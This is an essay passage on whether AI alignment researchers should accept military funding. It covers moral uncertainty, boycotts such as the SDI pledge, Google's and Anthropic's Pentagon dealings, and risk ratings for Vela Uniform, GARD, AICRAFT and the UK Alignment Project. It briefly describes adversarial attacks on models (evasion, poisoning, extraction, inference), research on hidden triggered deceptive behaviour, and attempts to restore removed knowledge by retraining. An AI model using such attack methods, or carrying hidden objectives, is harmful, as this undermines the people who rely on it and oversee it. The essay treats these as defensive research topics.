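Suppose a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, and a military safety project would lower its probability by one in ten million. The expected benefit is 800 lives (8 billion ÷ 10 million). Few people would let 800 people die to avoid contributing very slightly to someone else's wrongdoing.

But the project would almost certainly not save 800 people. If the researcher took part in ten million worlds, she would save everybody in one of them. In the other 9,999,999, her work would not affect whether the catastrophe happened, but she would still have helped the army. A threshold deontologist has to decide whether the threshold applies to expected lives or only to lives that somebody has a reasonable chance of saving.

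If the threshold for overriding a constraint is measured in expected lives, constraints have little force wherever extinction is possible. With eight billion people alive, lowering the risk of extinction by one in eight million is enough to meet a threshold of 1,000 lives. If ten quadrillion people could live in the future and their lives also count, a reduction of one in ten trillion is enough, and almost any project might offer that. But ignoring small probabilities can mean missing a large combined benefit. If ten thousand projects each lower the risk by one in ten million, together they lower it by one in a thousand, which saves eight million expected lives.

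Some small probabilities can be checked. If a vaccine is thought to cause a fatal reaction in one person in ten million, doctors can test that figure by seeing whether about 30 people die among 300 million recipients. Nobody can count the extinctions that a research project prevented. With eight billion people alive, a one in ten million chance of preventing extinction gives an expected benefit of 800 lives. One in ten billion also sounds modest, but it reduces the benefit to 0.8 lives. If no evidence favours one probability over the other, the number of lives is also a guess, even though it looks like a finding.

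Whether the project raises or lowers the risk is as much of a guess as the size of the effect. Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 51% chance that the project lowers the risk by one in ten million and a 49% chance that it raises it by the same amount. The expected benefit is then 2% of 800 lives, or 16 lives saved. If she moves two percentage points from the first possibility to the second, the result is an expected loss of 16 lives.

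People also tend to choose projects they have overestimated. If a researcher guesses the effects of 50 projects and picks the one with the highest estimate, her guess for that project was probably too high. She may also want the job, and that wish can easily influence a guess that nobody can check.

Rough numbers can still help her see what her decision depends on, but they are a much weaker justification for helping with a fairly certain wrong for the sake of a benefit she has guessed at.

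### Uncertainty about morality

The researcher may also be unsure whether there is a constraint against complicity at all. Philosophers call this *moral uncertainty*, and it could remain even if she knew exactly what the project would do. She could follow the moral theory she finds most likely, but then a theory she was 49% confident in could have no effect on her decision. Another proposal is to weight each theory's verdict by her confidence in it, much as she would weight uncertain outcomes by their probability.

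Suppose she is 80% confident that only the number of lives saved matters, and 20% confident that complicity matters as well. Suppose also that, if complicity matters, the tuner's is as bad as 5,000 deaths and the toolmaker's is a fortieth as bad, or 125 deaths. She then subtracts a fifth of each figure, taking 1,000 from the expected number of lives saved by the tuner's work and 25 from the number saved by the toolmaker's.

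| Expected lives saved | Value of the toolmaker's work | Value of the tuner's work |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | +775 | −200 |
| 16 | −9 | −984 |

If the expected number of lives saved is 800, she should write the software but refuse to tune the targeting system, even though she thinks there is an 80% chance that only the lives matter. If it is 16, she should refuse both.

But no one knows how to compare theories in this way. The figure of 5,000 deaths is invented, and the theories don't supply a common unit. A theory with extreme stakes can also determine the result even if she thinks it is unlikely to be true. If she gives even a 1% chance to an absolute constraint and treats breaking it as infinitely bad, she must always refuse. She must nearly always accept whatever seems to lower the risk of extinction if she gives a 1% chance to a theory on which quadrillions of future lives count in full.

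Even so, the answer for the tuner's work is more stable than the answer for the toolmaker's. At 16 expected lives, the toolmaker's work becomes worthwhile if the researcher's confidence in the constraint falls from 20% to 10%. The tuner's work becomes worthwhile only if that confidence falls below about a third of one percent.

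## Refusing or setting terms, and what each achieves

A researcher who turns down military money withholds her work, and other people may notice her refusal. They may ask her why, follow her example, or take her more seriously when she criticises the funder. Some scientists refuse mainly for these effects.

### Kuipers's testimony

Benjamin Kuipers, an American computer scientist, was a conscientious objector who did two years of civilian service instead of joining the army. In the late 1970s he spent a year at MIT on a DARPA grant, studying cognitive maps, the mental models people use to find their way around. He found that most of the interest in this work came from military agencies, which hoped to build cruise missiles that could navigate intelligently. He explains in his essay *Why don't I take military funding?* that he didn't want his life's work to contribute to war.

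Kuipers refuses military money even for harmless projects. He acknowledges that military agencies fund "virtuous research", but Trinity News quotes him as saying that his refusal is a testimony and that "a testimony has to be clear and visible to be useful". If he made an exception for an army project on artificial limbs, students who saw the grant on his website would learn that he takes military money, and only those who asked would find out which military projects he refuses.

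The word "useful" shows that Kuipers cares about the effect on others, so his reason applies only if people hear about his refusal. He is a professor who has lectured abroad on why he refuses military funding. Someone who doesn't apply to AICRAFT and tells no one sends no message, because nobody knows she considered it. If she explains herself publicly, some people may still think she objects to the safety research rather than to the client.

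Refusing all military funding also means losing good projects. In *Should Scientists and Engineers Resist Taking Military Money?*, Horgan gives the example of Gene Sharp, a political scientist who used a 1968 DARPA grant to study how nonviolent action brings about political change. Sharp's books reportedly inspired movements that toppled governments in Serbia, Georgia, Tunisia and Egypt. Under Kuipers's rule, Sharp would have had to find another funder or work without one.

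Horgan's own experience is less encouraging. In 2005, a defence contractor paid him for ideas about fighting terrorism. The only one he really expected to work was distributing Sharp's writings among people who might turn to terrorism. The contractor rejected it as "too political".

### Dissociating oneself

In *Symbolic Protest and Calculated Silence* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Hill considers why anyone should protest an injustice with no real chance of stopping it. He argues that people can have a reason to dissociate themselves from wrongdoers that doesn't depend on the results.

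Suppose a club votes to keep out black applicants. If a member disagrees but says nothing and keeps dining there, the club still acts in his name. If he resigns and says why, the policy may stay the same, but he has dissociated himself from the people who made it, and the people they excluded can see that he sides with them.

This reason comes from the member's relationship with the club and with its victims. It differs from integrity and complicity because it can apply even if he never built his life around racial equality and contributed nothing to the vote. Other considerations can outweigh it. For example, if the club would punish its black employees for his protest, he might do better to keep quiet.

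The more closely an alignment researcher is already associated with the military, the stronger her reason to dissociate herself from it. A DARPA programme manager who thinks the armed forces are fighting an unjust war has more reason to resign than an outsider has to turn down a two-week sprint. A researcher who takes the $1,000 and publicly condemns the war may also dissociate herself more clearly than one who declines and says nothing.

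### A rule instead of a judgement

A consequentialist can defend refusing all military money without appealing to dissociation. Suppose a researcher will receive ten military offers. Six would each do 10 units of good, and four would each do 20 units of harm. If she can tell them apart, she should accept the six good ones and do 60 units of good. If she can't, refusing them all is better than accepting them all, which would do 20 units of net harm.

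She may not be able to tell them apart, especially if her doctoral students need funding and her last grant is about to run out. Each offer may also be only slightly closer to weapons than the last. Nathaniel Borenstein, a computer scientist who had almost looked forward to being a conscientious objector, advised a NATO working group on military computer systems in 1987. He wrote that he had made his "first accommodation" with the military years before, as a graduate student. Through gradual steps like these, someone can end up far from where they started without making a single large decision, though this doesn't prove that he was wrong to go.

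Even so, case-by-case judgement does worse than the rule in this example only if she accepts all four harmful offers. If she recognises and refuses one of them, the two approaches do equally well. But if each harmful project did 40 units of harm, case-by-case judgement would do worse even if she accepted only two. So the argument for the rule depends on both a serious risk of self-deception and harms that are large compared with the benefits.

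Other people can also check whether a researcher follows a simple rule, such as taking no DARPA money. Scientific papers usually name their funders, so colleagues can see who paid for her work, but not whether she assessed every offer honestly. This makes it easier for a group to refuse together, because each member can see that the others are keeping their word. However, the funder is easier to check than the client, and the client often matters more. A rule against defence grants would still let someone work on military contracts at a private AI company.

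### The pledge against Star Wars

The largest test of collective refusal began in 1985, when four physicists started collecting signatures against the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's missile defence plan. They were John Kogut and Michael Weissman at Illinois, and Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright at Cornell. Signatories promised not to seek or accept SDI money. The pledge, which the American Physical Society has reprinted in part, warned that researchers who took part would "give legitimacy to this program" while its supporters were seeking more money from Congress.

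By May 1986, about 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including 57% of the faculty in the top 20 physics departments. Science for the People's *Science and the Military* (1988) counted more than 7,000 signatories in the United States and over 12,000 worldwide. In 112 science and engineering departments, at least half of the faculty had signed.

The boycott did not leave the programme short of researchers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* (1986), the SDI office said it had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals for basic research in early 1986 and could afford to fund only a tenth of them. Science for the People's own figures show that SDI funding for universities rose from $24 million in 1985 to $133.4 million in 1986, and was still $101.3 million in 1987, all in 1982 dollars. James Ionson, who ran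 the office's university research, later remarked that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one", though he had earlier wanted the country's most brilliant minds.

David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from a $1,000-a-day SDI advisory panel in 1985, argued that the programme would not exist if everyone who knew it couldn't produce a trustworthy shield refused to take part. But people who believed in the programme, or just needed a grant, could still apply. A boycott removes the sceptics first, and the researchers who remain may be less willing to report that something doesn't work.

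The pledge probably had more effect on politics. General James Abrahamson, who directed SDI, complained in 1986 that the campaign was "having a lot of impact" and that he would have liked many of the signatories on his side. Congress also tried to cut about $2 billion from the $5.7 billion Reagan wanted for 1988, though that would have left the budget nearly four times as large as in 1983. A congressional aide told Science for the People that he couldn't say how much of the change in mood was due to the boycott.

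Other scientists were also pressing Congress at the time. In April 1987, an American Physical Society study concluded that it would take at least ten years of intensive research just to learn whether lasers and similar weapons could ever provide an effective defence. More than 2,100 current and former employees of government and industrial laboratories signed a letter of concern instead of the pledge. Laboratory employees had little control over who paid for their work, so refusing SDI money could have meant resigning. Their letter suggests that scientists can weaken support for a programme without boycotting it.

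Ionson claimed that most signatories worked in fields unrelated to SDI. If he was right, they gave up money they would never have sought, so the pledge is weaker evidence that they were willing to make sacrifices. By signing, they still showed Congress what they thought of the programme. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reports a telephone poll of 549 randomly chosen physicists, of whom 54% thought SDI a step in the wrong direction and 29% disagreed. But 77% favoured basic laboratory research on it, so many physicists who doubted the programme may not have wanted their colleagues to refuse all of its money.

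The physicists in the poll also tended to approve of the Trident submarine and the cruise missile. A refusal by people like them is hard to dismiss as general hostility to the armed forces, so it can be taken as a judgment about SDI in particular. Kuipers's refusal of all military money is a clearer moral statement but gives Congress no reason to think one weapon is worse than another.

Some signatories had reasons closer to his. Harrison Barrett, an Arizona physicist, could have kept his Air Force funding and refused only SDI's, but decided not to draw "a fine line" and moved from optical computing to medical imaging. Andy Ruina, an engineer at Cornell, valued the boycott because it advertised the idea that scientists can be conscientious objectors.

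Jack Ruina disliked the pressure the boycott pledge put on others. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he shares the worries about SDI but argues that colleagues should judge one another's research on its academic merit, not on whether they approve of its sponsor. The pressure is real if the person collecting signatures will later vote on a colleague's promotion. Some of SDI's opponents at Cornell originally wanted to ban the research from campus. A university vice-president told Physics Today he thought they gave up because they realised that political and moral conditions on research would set a dangerous precedent. A voluntary pledge avoids most of that danger as long as nobody punishes those who don't sign.

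In *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, Kogut's main reason for the boycott was that SDI would make nuclear war more likely. So the organisers, unlike Kuipers, could have defended their refusal by the risk criterion alone. To make the same argument, AICRAFT's critics would need to show that alignment research for the military also increases risk.

### Google after Project Maven

Google's employees won a clearer victory in 2018. The company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees protested, and Google decided not to renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and for surveillance that violates international norms. Later that year it dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract.

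Project Maven continued with other companies. *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*, a column in Scientific American, describes an earlier hope that Google's decision would start a wider conversation about American militarism, and cites later protests at other technology companies as a sign that it might have begun.

In February 2025, Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, later explained the change by saying that the world had become more dangerous. He said the basic principle was that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. This replaces a fixed rule with case-by-case judgement, so outsiders can no longer tell from the terms of a contract whether Google has followed its principles. The change doesn't prove that money corrupted anyone's judgement, since people can honestly think that a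 rule has become too strict.

In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified work for "any lawful government purpose", although over 600 employees had signed a letter against classified contracts. The 2018 protest still affected the negotiations. The New York Times reported in March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to depend on Google because it had dropped a contract before and might do so again. A refusal can therefore make a client wary for years, but the Pentagon still signed once Google was willing.

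### Anthropic's two limits

A supplier can also accept military work but limit how the client uses it. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon banned mass surveillance within the United States and letting AI alone decide to kill people. When the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both limits, the company refused. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, then carried out the threat to label it a supply chain risk. According to Wiblin (2026), the government had previously applied that label only to foreign adversaries. The label bars a company from federal contracts and can scare away other firms that do business with the government.

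Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, objected that elected leaders, not company executives, should control the armed forces. Even a term such as "you cannot target innocent civilians" requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting, and Luckey didn't want a supplier to have a say in that. Wiblin accepts that this could be a reasonable ground for the Pentagon to end the contract and find a more convenient supplier, but he denies that it justifies punishing a company for declining to sell on other terms.

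Wiblin's argument is stronger. A proposed term is an offer, and the government is free to reject it. A secretary of defence might even welcome limits that would also bind a less scrupulous successor. But Luckey's point about interpretation still matters to anyone writing such terms, because a vague limit lets each side believe it got the terms it wanted until they disagree about a real operation.

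A federal judge later called the label "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", which may protect other companies that refuse similar demands. But the limits didn't spread through the industry. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline and claimed it protected the same two limits, though some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. The Pentagon then made agreements with companies including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services. Emil Michael, who is responsible for its research, described the agreements as a statement of support for "all lawful use cases" and said the Pentagon would never again rely on a single AI provider.

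Anthropic kept to its own limits but could not impose them on the Pentagon's other suppliers. Part of the reason is that, although the Pentagon valued Anthropic's models enough to fight over them, other models could do much of the same work. If several suppliers had insisted on the same terms, the Pentagon would have had fewer alternatives.

### An attempt to write binding terms

Alexander Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried to bring Google into such a coalition. He reasoned that Google wouldn't much mind if a hundred ordinary engineers resigned, but might give way to one person it couldn't easily replace. He also thought a large group would be easy to break up, because the company could offer its senior members bonuses to stay. So he focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who in 2018 had signed a pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous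 weapons. About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean to oppose any deal without firm limits.

Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal to give Google's leaders something specific to ask for. It set two main limits on the use of Google's AI. The AI could not help select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each attack, although it could support missile defence and logistics. The government also could not use it to turn bulk data into profiles of people who weren't already under investigation. Seven senior employees would review contracts, and a yearly report to Google's AI staff would disclose any decision to overrule them. To make this easier to accept, Turner capped the delay that reviews could cause to a contract at ten days and gave the cloud computing division two of the seven seats.

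According to Turner, Hassabis passed the proposal to policy staff, who never gave him an assessment. Under the contract Google signed, its AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no power to veto lawful military decisions. Turner then resigned. He knew of one other employee who had left over the deal.

Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, because he thinks such a threat would probably have won at least one binding term. But Google might have refused to yield, or made undisclosed concessions. Turner's argument about pledges is stronger. If people promise not to support autonomous weapons and then stay silent when their employer accepts a contract that could allow such weapons, others have less reason to believe the next pledge.

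Some evidence also supports staying. In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, although it officially cited a lack of resources. People inside a company may be able to stop a particular weapons project even if they can't change a general contract. The classified agreement makes that harder, because Google may never learn which projects its AI supports.

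Binding terms have the same problem. The Pentagon is likely to run the model on a classified network that Google can't see into, so Google couldn't read soldiers' queries to check whether a limit was being followed. Turner proposed that a neutral auditor, acceptable to both sides, verify compliance. Without a check like this, a limit on use depends mostly on the client's honesty.

### Terms for a research grant

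Anthropic and Google were selling access to models, which need servers, updates and technical support. A supplier can withhold these, although Anthropic's contract didn't allow it to cut the military off suddenly. A researcher with a grant produces a method or a result that the client can keep using after she leaves, so she has to get most of her protection before the work starts.

The right to publish is the most useful one to ask for, because she can exercise it herself. A reasonable contract might give DARPA thirty days to comment on a paper but no power to stop it. If she publishes the test for hidden objectives, civilian companies can use it and other researchers can look for its flaws. The military could still use the test, and publishing would be a bad idea if the paper taught people how to make models more dangerous.

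Owning the patent would let her offer the test to hospitals and other governments, but it would not let her stop the Pentagon from using it. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, a university or company can usually keep the patent on an invention it makes with federal money, but the government gets a permanent free licence to use the invention.

For the same reason, she can rarely set a realistic limit on what the client does with a finished method. She can more easily limit her own work. Her contract could say that she will test language models on public data and won't adapt the method to a targeting system or help anyone install it. The army could still hire another engineer to do those things, but she would be much less complicit for having made the tool without tuning it for that use.

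An AICRAFT applicant has little power to negotiate, since AE Studio can give her place to someone else. Asking about terms is still worthwhile because the answers are evidence about the client. If DARPA readily agrees that she may publish everything, she has less reason to fear secret uses. If nobody will say who can block a paper, she has learned something about the client that wasn't in the advertisement.

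A right to leave matters much more in a three-year grant than in a two-week sprint. If the grant pays four students, a researcher who leaves after a year ends their income, unless her university has promised to support them until they find other funding. She should also make sure that she will be allowed to say publicly why she left. Otherwise her colleagues may assume she found a better job, and the funder can recruit her replacement without having to answer her objection.

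## Applying the risk criterion to actual programmes

A researcher deciding whether to join a programme, refuse or ask for better terms needs some idea of how it will affect the risk of catastrophe. Few people could say whether an army has a 10% or a 40% chance of adopting a method, but most could find out whether the army has asked for it. Each question below replaces an input to the formula with something a reviewer can look up or ask about.

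| Question | What to look for | Input |
|---|---|---|
| What failure does the work address? | An accident or experiment in which the failure happened, and how many people it could kill | r |
| Who can use the result, and who will see it? | The funding call, the client's other projects and the plan for publication | a, h |
| Does it make a dangerous system easier to field? | A system that the client has built but is holding back for lack of this result | h |
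| Would it happen otherwise? | Other funders, rejected applicants and earlier versions of the same work | c |
| What do the contract terms say? | Who owns the results, who can delay a paper and who can redirect the work | a, h |
| What observation would show the estimate wrong? | A prediction with a date, written down before the work starts | all |

The list leaves out p, the chance that the research succeeds, because ordinary grant reviewers already estimate that.

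When judging a test for hidden objectives, a reviewer can ask whether the military client has a planning system that it won't connect to its command network because it can't rule out such objectives. If it does, a successful test will probably lead the client to connect the system, and the reviewer can then ask what the system plans. This is much more useful than asking whether a military could misuse the test, because the answer to that is yes for nearly every military.

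Writing down a dated prediction helps because people are good at explaining away surprises. Suppose a reviewer predicts that civilian laboratories will use the test within two years, but after two years only military contractors use it. If she wrote the prediction down, she will find it harder to convince herself that she expected this all along.

Each programme below has a rating, which is the estimated chance that it makes a catastrophe less likely than if nobody had funded it. A rating of 50% means that the evidence favours neither direction. The range after each rating covers the estimates that informed people could reasonably hold. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and they don't reflect the size of the effect, so a two-week project can get the same rating as a thirty-year programme that matters far more.

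### Vela Uniform

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating an end to nuclear tests on 31 October 1958. According to *Vela Uniform, the Nation's Quest for Better Detection of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a paper written about two years later, the US government would sign only a treaty with an effective control system. Underground tests were the hardest to police because they shake the earth much as earthquakes do, so a government that wanted to cheat could hope its rivals would mistake a test for an earthquake.

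On 2 September 1959, after a panel of experts had recommended more research, the Defense Department started a programme called Vela and gave the money to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA). Vela Uniform covered underground explosions. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) lists Vela's goals as detecting smaller explosions, telling them apart from earthquakes, locating them more precisely and developing methods for inspecting a suspected site.

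ARPA funded the programme. Its clients included the Air Force, which did the monitoring, and the diplomats who had to know what they could verify. The programme spent $202 million on seismology before 1970. ARPA budgeted another $262 million for seismic research from 1970 to 1987, not adjusted for inflation. The yearly budget fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, then rose to $16 million by 1987.

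ARPA paid for instruments as well as theory. DARPA's *Vela* credits the agency with overseeing the World Wide Standardized Seismograph Network, whose stations recorded earthquakes and explosions with matching instruments. ARPA also paid for arrays, groups of seismometers that together detect weaker signals than any one could alone. In the 1980s it put a growing share of the budget into regional arrays and a computing centre, the Center for Seismic Studies, which became the prototype of the international data centre for a treaty banning all nuclear tests.

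DARPA's account connects Vela with the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But Vela Uniform's seismology contributed little to that treaty, which left underground tests legal, and Vela satellites watched for explosions in the atmosphere. Seismology mattered much more to the 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and to the comprehensive ban that countries began signing in 1996. *Seismology in Support of Negotiation, Implementation, and Verification* goes further and credits Pentagon agencies led by DARPA with the technical basis for all American test ban negotiations. A technical basis doesn't guarantee an agreement, though, and the US Senate voted against the comprehensive ban in 1999, after four decades of this research.

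The research also served the armed forces. The Pentagon wanted to "determine characteristics of foreign nuclear explosions", which is intelligence about rivals' weapons as well as a way to check on a treaty. A seismologist who made it easier to estimate the size of an explosion helped the Air Force judge how powerful a new Soviet warhead was. The researchers needed explosions to study, so the programme set off some of its own.

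Even so, h was probably small. Detecting a Soviet test doesn't make an American bomb work better, and a lack of seismographs was not holding back any American weapon. The results were also hard to keep secret, since the network had stations around the world and DARPA paid for workshops and for projects in other countries.

Whether the work would have happened without Pentagon money depends on the year. In 1959 no civilian agency was likely to spend such sums on seismology. By fiscal year 1997, the Department of Energy planned to spend $11.6 million on seismic methods, and the Pentagon's new treaty office planned to spend $7.1 million on outside seismology research. A seismologist who turned down Pentagon money in 1997 would have been much easier to replace than one who did so in 1960.

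Vaiana defends AICRAFT as basic research, but earlier basic research in the same budget category, 6.1, had a planned route to military use. From 1991 to 1996 the Air Force ran a 6.1 university programme whose results were meant to help monitor nuclear tests. ARPA and the Air Force's monitoring centre reviewed proposals for relevance, in addition to ordinary peer review, and a separate 6.2 programme was responsible for carrying the results into operations. Many leading seismologists stayed out of the 6.1 programme, but the National Research Council links this to its unstable funding, not to any objection to the Air Force.

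Vela Uniform rates about 80%, with a range from 60% to 90%. Governments accept limits more easily when they can verify that their rivals are keeping to them. A rule like Kuipers's against all military money would have kept a seismologist from working on the programme.

Some reviewers would rate it below 50%. If a government says it will sign only when it can detect cheating, officials who dislike the treaty can always ask for better detection, and a research programme gives everyone a respectable reason to wait. Meanwhile, nuclear stockpiles kept growing until the 1980s. A reviewer who thinks test bans mostly made the arms race look less dangerous would think better verification added to that false reassurance.

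The rating depends most on whether American officials would have accepted the later treaties with only the seismology of 1959. Historians could look for the answer in the records of those decisions. If the officials would have signed anyway, the programme mainly gave the Air Force better intelligence, and the rating should fall to about 55%.

### GARD

Sixty years later the agency took on another detection problem. Small changes to an image can cause a machine-learning system to misread it. In an example from DARPA (2019), a self-driving car's software mistook an altered stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign, though any driver would have recognised it. The agency called this an "acute safety challenge" and started Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) to find defences against many attacks, including ones nobody had tried yet.

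DARPA funded GARD and chose several teams for it. Intel led one of them with Georgia Tech, in a four-year project that Intel described as multimillion-dollar. The total cost is less clear, but DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that the Pentagon asked for $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending.

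The best-known outputs are free software. DARPA (2021) describes Armory, a testbed in which researchers run a defence against known attacks and then change the scenario to see whether it still holds. Armory uses a library called the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which covers four kinds of attack:

- evasion, where the attacker alters an input to fool a finished model;
- poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the data that developers train it on;
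- extraction, where the attacker copies a model by querying it many times;
- inference, where the attacker works out what was in the training data.

According to MeriTalk, the programme's manager compared this openness to cryptography, where methods have improved because anyone may try to break them. Attackers also learn from open tools, but a shared collection of known attacks probably helps defenders more, because defenders have to guard against every method that works and an attacker needs only one.

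GARD's main known user is the Pentagon. In March 2024 Matt Turek, a deputy director of one of DARPA's offices, said that DARPA had passed some of the tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. That office promotes the use of AI across the Defense Department and could adapt the tools to military needs. Turek called the defences state of the art, but he was assessing research his own agency had paid for, and a reviewer can't tell from his description how often the defences fail.

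His example of the danger was a sticker that makes software mistake a tank for a school bus. An army relying on that software may fail to destroy the tank, and if the software makes the opposite mistake, the army may attack a bus full of children. A more robust classifier makes both mistakes less often, so the same GARD code could protect civilians and make a weapon more effective. GARD also explicitly aimed to make military systems easier to field. The budget documents that DefenseScoop quotes describe the intended systems as "suitable for use in adversarial environments".

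Some of this would have happened without GARD. The toolbox began outside the programme, which paid to develop it further, and some of the new algorithms came from work with researchers at Google. Companies also have their own reasons to want robust products, as Critch pointed out.

GARD rates about 50%, with a range from 35% to 65%. Most of the failures it addresses would kill a few people rather than millions, so its effect on the risk of catastrophe is probably tiny in either direction. An ordinary consequentialist, who also counts road deaths, could reasonably rate it higher.

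A reviewer who worries about accidental war might imagine missile-detection software reporting a missile that isn't there because someone has fed it a carefully designed pattern of noise. That reviewer would want GARD to succeed and might give it 70%. Another who worries about autonomous weapons might point out that a sticker is one of the few defences available to people targeted by such a weapon, and give it 30%.

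GARD's rating would change most with evidence of what the Pentagon's AI office does when a system fails the tests. If the office has kept even one important system out of use because of a bad result, the rating should rise to about 65%. If it has only used good results to speed up approvals, the rating should fall by about as much.

DARPA has moved on to other ways of making AI dependable, including CLARA, a programme it launched in February 2026 (Daigle 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*). CLARA combines machine learning with automated reasoning so that engineers can prove things about what a system will do. GARD's researchers tried to stop an enemy from tricking a system, while CLARA's want guarantees about how the system reasons even when nobody is attacking it. CLARA covers defence and commercial uses, so a reviewer would again have to ask who adopts the results.

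### AICRAFT

AICRAFT, which DARPA funds, is tiny by comparison. AE Studio's advertisement gave no total budget, but the six researchers' stipends add up to $6,000 and the promised engineering comes to at least 360 hours. AE Studio's published terms leave much unspecified.

| Matter | What AE Studio published | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of projects | AE Studio evaluates the proposals | Detailed criteria, which AE Studio avoided in order to keep the call broad |
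| Contract | The researcher or her employer signs a subcontract with AE Studio | Which of DARPA's conditions the subcontract passes on |
| Ownership | Nothing | Whether the researcher, AE Studio or the government owns the results |
| Publication | The researcher receives a final report | Whether she may publish it, along with the code and data |
| Three-month extension | AE Studio recommends promising pilots to DARPA | Who at DARPA decides, and by what standard |
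| Larger programme | AE Studio hopes for one | Who decides, and what it would be for |

Someone commenting on the advertisement asked who was evaluating the proposals and who would decide whether to expand the programme. The commenter said this mattered because officials who want today's language models to be more reliable will choose different projects from officials who expect AI systems to surpass people and want those systems to be safe. Vaiana answered only the question about proposals.

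We can't tell which failure AICRAFT addresses until AE Studio names the six projects. But c is high if the company chose ideas that had no other backers, as it planned to.

The client is harder to identify. DARPA may only want to learn whether the arrangement works. But DARPA also helps to build weapons, and in July 2026 it announced that an AI agent had flown an F-16 in tests meant to allow "rapid, scalable combat AI development" (DARPA, 2026). A test for hidden objectives in language models might be useless in software that flies a fighter, though it would be more useful in a system that plans the mission.

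AE Studio's ideas about alignment also affect h. It argues that as AI models keep learning after deployment, the alignment most likely to survive is the kind that also makes a model more capable, because each improvement then preserves it. This is a sensible response to developers dropping safety measures that slow a model down. But if AE Studio chooses ideas on this basis, the successful ones will tend to give the client more powerful systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika would want to see that safety improved by more than it would have anyway.

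AE Studio was due to tell applicants its decisions by late April 2026. In an 11 May summary of its work, the company listed AICRAFT as active and described it as "alignment research sprints with partner labs". It also listed a second DARPA project, on finding and removing deceptive behaviour that stays hidden in a model until something triggers it. As of early October, no report from the AICRAFT sprints appears to be public. This is only weak evidence of secrecy, since researchers often need more than six months to publish and may not think a failed two-week pilot is worth writing up.

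AE Studio did publish a method that gives some idea of where its research can go. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), which the company also lists on a Pentagon marketplace. Vaiana is a co-author, but nothing connects the paper with AICRAFT. GRAM adds a small module to a language model for each sensitive subject, such as virology. Training on a virology text always changes the virology module but only sometimes changes the rest of the model. Much of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module, and the developer can switch the module off for users who shouldn't have that knowledge.

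Roland and colleagues first tried this on a collection of children's stories, with modules for four topics. When a topic's module was on, the model predicted stories on that topic about as well as an ordinary model that had done 95% of the training. On one topic whose module was off, it did only as well as an ordinary model after 61% of the training. They then used real texts on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and trained models of up to five billion parameters. They retrained these models on 512 passages about the forbidden subject to see whether the missing knowledge would come back. GRAM resisted this retraining much better than methods that remove knowledge after training, but they expect that someone with far more data could recover part of the knowledge.

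A company could use GRAM to keep dangerous virology out of a public chatbot, which would lower the risk of catastrophe, but a weapons laboratory could use it to give its own staff a module that nobody else has. Roland and colleagues want to limit such knowledge to trusted users with a legitimate need, and a government agency that buys the method will probably consider itself trusted. But the paper is public, so outsiders can at least check the method and use it. If AICRAFT's terms allow the same, that counts in its favour.

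The six sprints alone would rate about 65%. If each idea has a 5% chance of turning out to be important, the chance that at least one will is roughly one in four. A sprint is also too short to build much that an army could field.

But AE Studio hopes the sprints will lead to much more government money, and that possibility matters more than the sprints do. Suppose the sprints are worth 1 unit of risk reduction and have a 10% chance of leading to a large military alignment programme. If that programme would be worth between −50 and +50 units, the chance of it adds between −5 and +5, so AICRAFT as a whole is worth between −4 and +6. The overall rating is therefore only about 55%, with a range from 30% to 75%.

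Someone who thinks the Pentagon will field unreliable AI unless alignment researchers step in would be near the top of that range, while someone who thinks its main problem is how to get machines to carry out unjust orders would be near the bottom. Learning why the officials who decide on expansion want alignment would change either person's view most. A reviewer could decide now to raise the rating if four or more of the six final reports, including any that describe failures, are public by April 2027, and to lower it if DARPA's next call on the subject is for applied work and lets the agency block papers.

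### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute's fund is a useful comparison because its lead funder is a civilian government body. The institute announced the fund in *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) with over £15 million. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients could also get computing time and advice from the institute's researchers.

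The institute describes the failures it wants to prevent more clearly than AICRAFT does. In *Our priority research areas*, it asks for work on stopping AI systems from doing things that endanger collective security, even if they try to, and on designing systems that don't try. On LessWrong, these are called control and alignment. AE Studio also asked for both, so a researcher could have taken almost the same proposal to either programme.

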